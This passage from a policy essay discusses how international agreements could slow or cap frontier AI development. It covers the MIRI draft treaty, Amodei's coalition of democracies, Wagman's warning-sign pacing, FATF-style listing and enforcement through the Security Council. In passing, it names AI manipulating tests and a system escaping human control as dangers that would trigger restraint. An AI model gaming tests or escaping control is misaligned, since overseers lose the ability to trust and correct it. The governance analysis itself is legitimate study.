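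Third states would gain some protection against a single dominant power and against terrorists, but like the small states that once benefited from the balance of power, they would have no vote and no enforceable promise. A country that hosted another state's data centre might also become a target. The deterrence part of the plan does not depend on recognition, since it would work through fear even if every other government disapproved.

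The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the cap in the example. It would also require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring, and would stop research that brought superintelligence closer.

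This draft would require more of the leading AI states than of any others, because they have the most to give up, and the cap would bind them too. In that respect it is fairer than the nuclear bargain. Third states would keep today's AI applications and get relief from a danger they could not stop alone. But the draft also lets its parties act against countries that never joined. Outside emergencies, they should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by force. The draft forbids using such action as a pretext for conquest or regime change. This limit is valuable, but countries that refused to join would have had no part in setting it.

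In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in AI and keep key resources such as chips from its adversaries. It would offer a share of the benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. This is the most explicit offer in any of these plans, but it makes access conditional on political loyalty. China would initially be among the adversaries. Wagman reports that Amodei has since called for pacing AI development through measures that would ultimately include China.

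Wagman's own proposal focuses on when to slow AI development rather than on its overall speed. The United States and China would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making cleverer attempts to manipulate tests. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, the two countries would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous. Other countries would benefit from this restraint without taking on any duty, but they would have to trust the two powers' choice of warning signs.

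The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman used to chair, shows how a small club can influence other states. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, including countries that are not members. Banks are wary of listed countries, so many of them have changed their laws to get off the lists. A list of states with unsafe AI laboratories could work similarly. It would not order states to act, but a listed country could fairly ask who had judged it and how to appeal.

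Zhang and Du make the most limited proposal, which is that the United States and China cooperate on containing incidents. In their view, the United States could do this without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its AI development. This would be crisis control in Bull's sense, and third states would have little reason to object to it. But it would do little about a danger that came from the pace of development itself.

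### Enforcement without consent

Some dangers shrink as more states cooperate. If half the world cuts its emissions, the climate warms more slowly. But those who favour enforcing AI limits on everyone fear that a single system that escapes human control could harm every country. Restraint by 192 states would then offer little protection if one refused. Their restraint might even tempt that state to continue, because it would have no competitors left.

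A treaty may also come too late, since the training run in the example takes 87 days and treaties usually take years. If the harm is irreversible, nobody can wait for it to happen and then demand compensation. The people of other countries have not agreed to the risk that the holdout is taking with their lives, so insisting on the holdout's consent means, in a sense, doing without theirs. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it is close to the exception that Vattel made for a nation that openly threatens the safety of all.

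One reply is that the danger lies mainly with the two countries that would do the enforcing, since about 82 per cent of AI compute has gone to them. Until they stop, a third state with less than 1 per cent is unlikely to cause the first disaster, so ordering it to stop would do little for anyone's safety. This reply weakens once the two leaders have stopped, because the holdout could then catch up with them.

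By that point they would have other ways of slowing it down. A state can refuse to sell chips to another state without having any authority over it, and so few companies make advanced chips that a refusal could be very effective. It would not be perfect, because smugglers have already moved more than six times as many chips as the planned run would need, if Epoch AI's middle estimate is right.

The risk of mistakes is a more serious objection. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a model for customers. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. An attack on the wrong data centre could start a war, which may also be irreversible. The risk of error is greater when the same state accuses, judges and enforces, and would lose its lead if the accused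 succeeded.

The need for speed is a good reason to settle the procedure beforehand, and one already exists. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Most states had no vote on it, and some objected that the Council was legislating for the world, but all had promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can act within days when its members agree.

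The United States and China could ask the Security Council to make their compute cap binding on all states. They would need the votes of at least seven other members, and Britain, France and Russia would have to not veto it. This requires far less than the consent of every state, but the two powers would still have to show their evidence and offer terms that others could accept. If they could not win seven votes, their evidence or terms would probably be at fault.

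A permanent member might still block the cap for selfish reasons while a dangerous run went ahead. A state that then disabled the data centre, acting alone, could plead necessity within the narrow limits of that plea. Even if the plea succeeded, the state would need the Council's authority or the host country's agreement to inspect the next data centre.
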